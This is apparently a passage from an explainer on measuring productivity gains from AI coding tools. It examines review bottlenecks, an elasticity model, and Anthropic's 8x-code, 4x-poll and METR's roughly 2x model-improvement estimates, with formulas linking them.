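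The 1.36x also assumes that the hours saved on coding go into the work that fills the other 28 hours. On a real team, the person who saves time is often not the one who needs more of it. Suppose a team's programmers submit 20 pull requests a week and its two senior reviewers can review 25. If agents double submissions to 40, the team merges 25, a gain of 1.25x, and the queue grows by 15 a week. The team can clear it by training more reviewers or reviewing less carefully, as the company with the target did.

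### What an elasticity of 0.25 adds

The 40-hour example assumes that every feature needs the same amount of code and the same amount of checking, but extra code can sometimes make up for missing attention. A programmer can have an agent write three versions and keep the one that passes the tests, or add tests that save the reviewer some reading. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough of one input can raise output without limit, however little there is of the other.

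Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is how strongly a stage responds to a small increase from the stage before. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fit the effects of autocomplete, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. They got θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The third column below applies the formula from stage to stage, starting from a 3.3-fold rise in lines. The last column starts from an unlimited supply of code.

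| Measure | Measured for autocomplete | Model, 3.3 times the lines | Model, unlimited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

In this model, a tool that writes unlimited code for free leads to hardly more releases than autocomplete did in 2022, because the elasticity is low. With an elasticity of 1 and the same θ, the 3.3-fold rise in lines would raise releases by about 33%, and more code would keep raising them.

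The model also gives a reason to expect more from agents. Under the model, a tool that only wrote lines as fast as supervised agents do would raise the number of files by 59%, but the measured rise was 187%. Agents must therefore be helping with later stages too, and each stage they take over leaves one fewer where the gain shrinks.

The 0.25 is a rough figure. Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five data points, assumed that every stage works alike and call the result suggestive. The effects of Docker, which doesn't write code, also shrink along the chain, from 183% for lines to 23% for commits and 12% for releases. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that AI tools had much larger effects at every stage. Agents did, but autocomplete, which they used to estimate the elasticity, had smaller effects than Docker on files, pull requests and releases. Some of the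 pattern may come from lines being a more volatile measure than releases. The evidence for a bottleneck is stronger inside the firms, where researchers observed reviews directly.

### Other explanations for the missing releases

The extra code may be worth less than the code people wrote before. When writing an app takes almost no effort, people will write apps that weren't worth the trouble earlier, and most of these will find no users. The app-store figures fit this explanation well. Wordy code, which inflates line counts as described earlier, explains less because it can't inflate the number of pull requests or releases.

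Users may also be slow to respond, since search results and recommendations have room for only so many apps. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on agents. If good new apps need a year to find an audience, a three-month window will miss them. Their data can't distinguish poor apps from good ones that nobody has found yet. Longer follow-up could help, since only good apps should catch up over time.

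A count of releases misses some benefits. A release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single fix. Many online services update their software several times a day without publishing numbered versions, and companies write a great deal of software for their own staff. Jira issues cover this kind of work, which makes Chen and Stratton's result harder to dismiss. But a count of Jira issues would still leave out a script that a programmer wrote in ten minutes without opening an issue, and it wouldn't show whether she solved an issue better than she otherwise would have.

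These explanations are probably all partly true, but they have different implications for a company. If review is holding back useful work, more reviewers or better automatic checks should raise output. If the extra code isn't very useful, clearing the queue will only release more of it. The company with the target came close to testing this when it gave much of its reviewing to AI and its merged pull requests kept rising. But He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data for the company, so they couldn't tell how much the added code accomplished.

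## Checking one claim: eight times more code per engineer

The studies in the last section used detailed records and estimated what people would have produced without AI. Company announcements often give only a multiple. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as before. This is a good claim to check because Anthropic published other figures with it, explained some of them in footnotes, and later let METR examine its internal data. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public.

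### What the 8x counts

The 8x figure compares lines of code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the same measure for 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that Anthropic's chart counts anyone who authored code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. Each period's figure is the total code divided by the number of contributors, so it is a mean, although Anthropic writes of "the typical engineer". Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day. If nine of them now merge 300 lines and the tenth runs dozens of agents and merges 5,300, the mean is 8 times as high but the median is only 3 times as high.

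The definition of a contributor can also lower the figure. If sales staff start merging small changes with Claude's help, they reduce the average unless they write more than an engineer does.

Anthropic's text and footnotes don't mention a cap on the size of the changes counted. Suppose 500 contributors each merge 100 lines per working day. Over a quarter with 65 working days, they would merge 3.25 million lines. A single automated change of a million lines would then raise the quarter's average by 31%.

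Anthropic gives two base periods, 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 in the body. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so 2024 alone gives about the same result as Kwa's four years. Adding 2025 would lower the multiple, because output had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of that year. If 2025 averaged 1.6 times the old level, a five-year base that weights each year equally would turn 8x into 7.1x. Compared with the last quarter of 2025 alone, output rose 3.2x in half a year.

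The human baseline is Anthropic's own staff in earlier years. The company gives no separate figure for people who worked there in both periods, and it measures time in days, not hours.

A line counts once it is merged, but the review before merging has changed. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

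No one randomly assigned engineers to work with or without AI, so the only evidence of what would have happened without it is the earlier trend. Lines of code per engineer stayed flat for four years and then rose steeply, so most of the extra lines are hard to explain without AI. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to write unnecessary code. Even so, it calls the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

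The eightfold rise is large compared with the rise at other AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. Their median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024 (a 183% increase). Part of the gap between 2.8x and 8x may be because the first figure is a median and the second a mean. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines at these organisations meanwhile fell by about half.

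### The share that Claude wrote

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November the share was above 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

The May figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. The company calls it conservative because the records have gaps and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that conventional tools generated. Its leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code.

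The same difference in definition caused a dispute in 2025. That March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In the autumn he said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, put AI's share of merged lines at about 50%. Counting every useful script, including those run only once, brought the share closer to 90%. Redwood's estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't check it either.

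The 80% and 8x figures can be checked against each other. If a contributor merged one unit of code a day before 2025, she now merges eight, and Claude writes at least 6.4 of them. That leaves up to 1.6 units from other sources, compared with the old total of one. It seems unlikely that people now write 60% more code by hand, since one employee Anthropic quotes had written none for five months. More likely, the remainder includes a lot of generated files and unattributed Claude code, as the company's footnote suggests.

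Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### Two estimates by staff

Anthropic supports the 8x figure with a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x.

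Kwa puts the code figure for the same months at 5.8x, so the 4x should be compared with that and not with the 8x from the following quarter. The poll also covered only researchers, while the line count covers everyone who contributes code.

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4x, partly because METR's trials had shown that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

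Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a 4x gain can mean very different things. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having everyone think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, which is a much stronger claim. Redwood estimated the gain in that stronger sense at about 1.55x, with low confidence. Anthropic's later wording about "regardless" projects helps because it excludes work people would have skipped without AI.

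The second estimate concerns that kind of work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. At 230 working days a year, that is a little over a day per fix, which is believable for someone who has to learn unfamiliar code each time. If the people who already knew each part of the code could have made each fix in two hours, the total would be about 1,600 hours, or ten months of work for one person.

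Neither figure is a saving, because Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. Readers also can't calculate a speedup from them, because the company doesn't say how long the engineer spent supervising and checking. The fall in errors is better evidence than the four-year figure because it measures what the fixes achieved.

### A program that runs 52 times as fast

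Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

These multiples measure how fast the program runs. If the original program took an hour, the person's version would take 15 minutes and Claude's about 70 seconds. Claude's version is 13 times as fast as the person's, but that doesn't mean Claude works 13 times as fast. To compare working speed, we would need to know how long Claude took to reach a 4x speedup, or what speedup a person could reach with the same time and computing power.

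Anthropic also notes in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so 52x doesn't measure how much faster real training runs would be. The company considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. That seems right, and the rise from 3x to 52x in a year is strong evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of task.

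In November, METR tried turning such a task into a measure of time. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned each to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The pilot compares two models, so it can't measure the gain over working without AI, but its result is in hours of human work.

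### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the company's models are improving, not how much its engineers produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

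The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's internal version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. A statistical method estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together, so the models needn't all take the same tests. Analysts then plot the scores against time, fit one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divide the later slope by the earlier. If the score rose 10 points a year before the bend and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9x.

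METR's actual estimate was 1.9x for the period since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5x to 2.8x, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1x and 2.9x. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Its overall judgement was "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it may not carry over to messier work.

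The result depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7x to 1.9x.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to withhold details that could help other AI developers. Readers can therefore check the index but not most of this evidence.

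They also have reason to want more detail, because the company's public and private statements differed in emphasis. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling due to AI.

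METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also use computing power to run experiments, and that if AI makes them faster, the company has a reason to buy more computing power. If researchers' speed and experimental computing power both triple, research goes three times as fast in the model Tadepalli uses, but the faster researchers alone would have brought it to only 1.8x. AI would then account for about two fifths of the gain. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic is under half.

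### How 8x, 4x and about 2x can all be true

The three figures measure different things over different periods.

| Figure | What it compares | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 8x | mean lines merged per contributor per day | spring 2026 against 2021–2024 |
| 4x | researchers' median estimate of their output with and without AI | March 2026 |
| about 2x | yearly improvement in the company's models | since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 |

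Getting from lines to researchers' output requires an assumption about how much of their work is coding. Kwa assumes that it was half before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of the model:

researcher speedup = (code multiple)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8x

The result depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. The speedup would be 1.9x if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3x if it took 70%.

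Getting from there to the pace of AI progress takes two more steps, for which Redwood Research offers rough formulas. Research progress rises with the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55, because experiments still need computing power. Research in turn accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, and the other third comes from larger training runs, which the formula holds at their old pace:

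research progress = (researcher speedup)^0.55

AI progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

The table applies these steps to several readings of Anthropic's figures.

| Starting point | Researcher speedup | Research progress | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x lines, all as useful as before | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 8x lines, but 1.83 times as wordy | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 8x lines, 1.5 times as wordy and half of little value | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
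| 4x in the staff poll | 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which programmers wrote more lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kwa doubts wordiness explains much of the recent rise, because Claude already wrote most of the code when the multiple was 2.5x. The third row follows an objection by Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, who gives more weight to wordy and low-value code and thinks no single measure can settle the question. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x.

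Running the formulas backward from METR's result gives an estimate of how much faster researchers are working. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for about 1.7x. Researchers would then have to be about 3.8 times as fast, which is close to the staff poll. If AI causes only half of the increase, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate. The disagreement over computing power therefore affects this estimate more than the exact line count does.

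The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which means a 4x researcher speedup would speed up AI progress by between 1.3x and 2.1x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a higher figure from METR's result, estimating that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a 4x to 9x speedup of researchers, and perhaps 10x by now, since each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x with the newest internal models.

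### Separating more work from longer code

Lines per person can rise because people finish more pieces of work or because each piece has more lines:

lines per person = pieces of work per person × lines per piece

An eightfold rise in code per engineer could come from different mixes of more work and longer code, such as four times the work at twice the length. At the company that ordered its output doubled, both the amount of work and the length of code per piece of work grew.

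The limit on the 40-hour feature in the last section also applies at Anthropic. If Kwa is right that half of a researcher's time used to go to work other than coding, and every project still needs those hours, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects. An eightfold rise in lines would then mean at least four times as many lines per project. If AI also halved those other hours, people could finish up to four times as many projects, each with at least twice the code.

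Some of the extra code per project may be useful. A researcher might build a tool that replaces hours of reading results by hand, or test five ideas in code instead of arguing about which is best. In Kwa's fuller model, how people divide their time depends on how well code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), coding must have become 23 times as fast to explain the eightfold increase in code, and people must now spend about 17% of their time coding. If it replaces other work well (an elasticity of 2), coding is less than five times as fast and takes 83% of their time.

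Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how its staff divide their time. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they require enormous coding speedups, but the GitHub study in the last section estimated a related quantity at about 0.25. If the value at Anthropic is anywhere near that, a large part of the 8x increase probably comes from longer or less valuable code.

Other records would show more directly whether the same work now takes more lines of code. Anthropic could have people and Claude implement the same features, have blind reviewers confirm that the results do the same job, and compare the line counts. It could publish the median contributor's increase and the number of lines still in use after six months, excluding generated files. It could also count finished experiments, resolved bugs and features in use per person, checking that their average size had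 stayed the same. If those counts rose about threefold while lines rose eightfold, each piece of work would take about 2.7 times as many lines as before.

None of these would show what the same people would have done without AI. Few researchers at an AI company would agree to stop using it, so a trial like METR's pilot, which randomly assigns people to a newer or an older model, may be the most practical substitute. The trial would also need to record the time people spend reviewing and repairing code.

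### Questions to ask about a claim like this

- Are the lines written, added or merged, and do they include tests, generated files and very large changes?
- Is the multiple a mean or a median, and who counts as an engineer?
- What is the base period, and were people already using AI then?
- Who decides that a piece of work is finished, and has that standard changed?
- How many hours did people spend instructing, checking and repairing?
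- Did anyone measure how long the work takes without AI, or is the figure an estimate? Would anyone have done that work by hand?
- Does the multiple describe a person's output, the speed of a program or the progress of the whole company?
- What else grew over the same period, such as staff or computing power?
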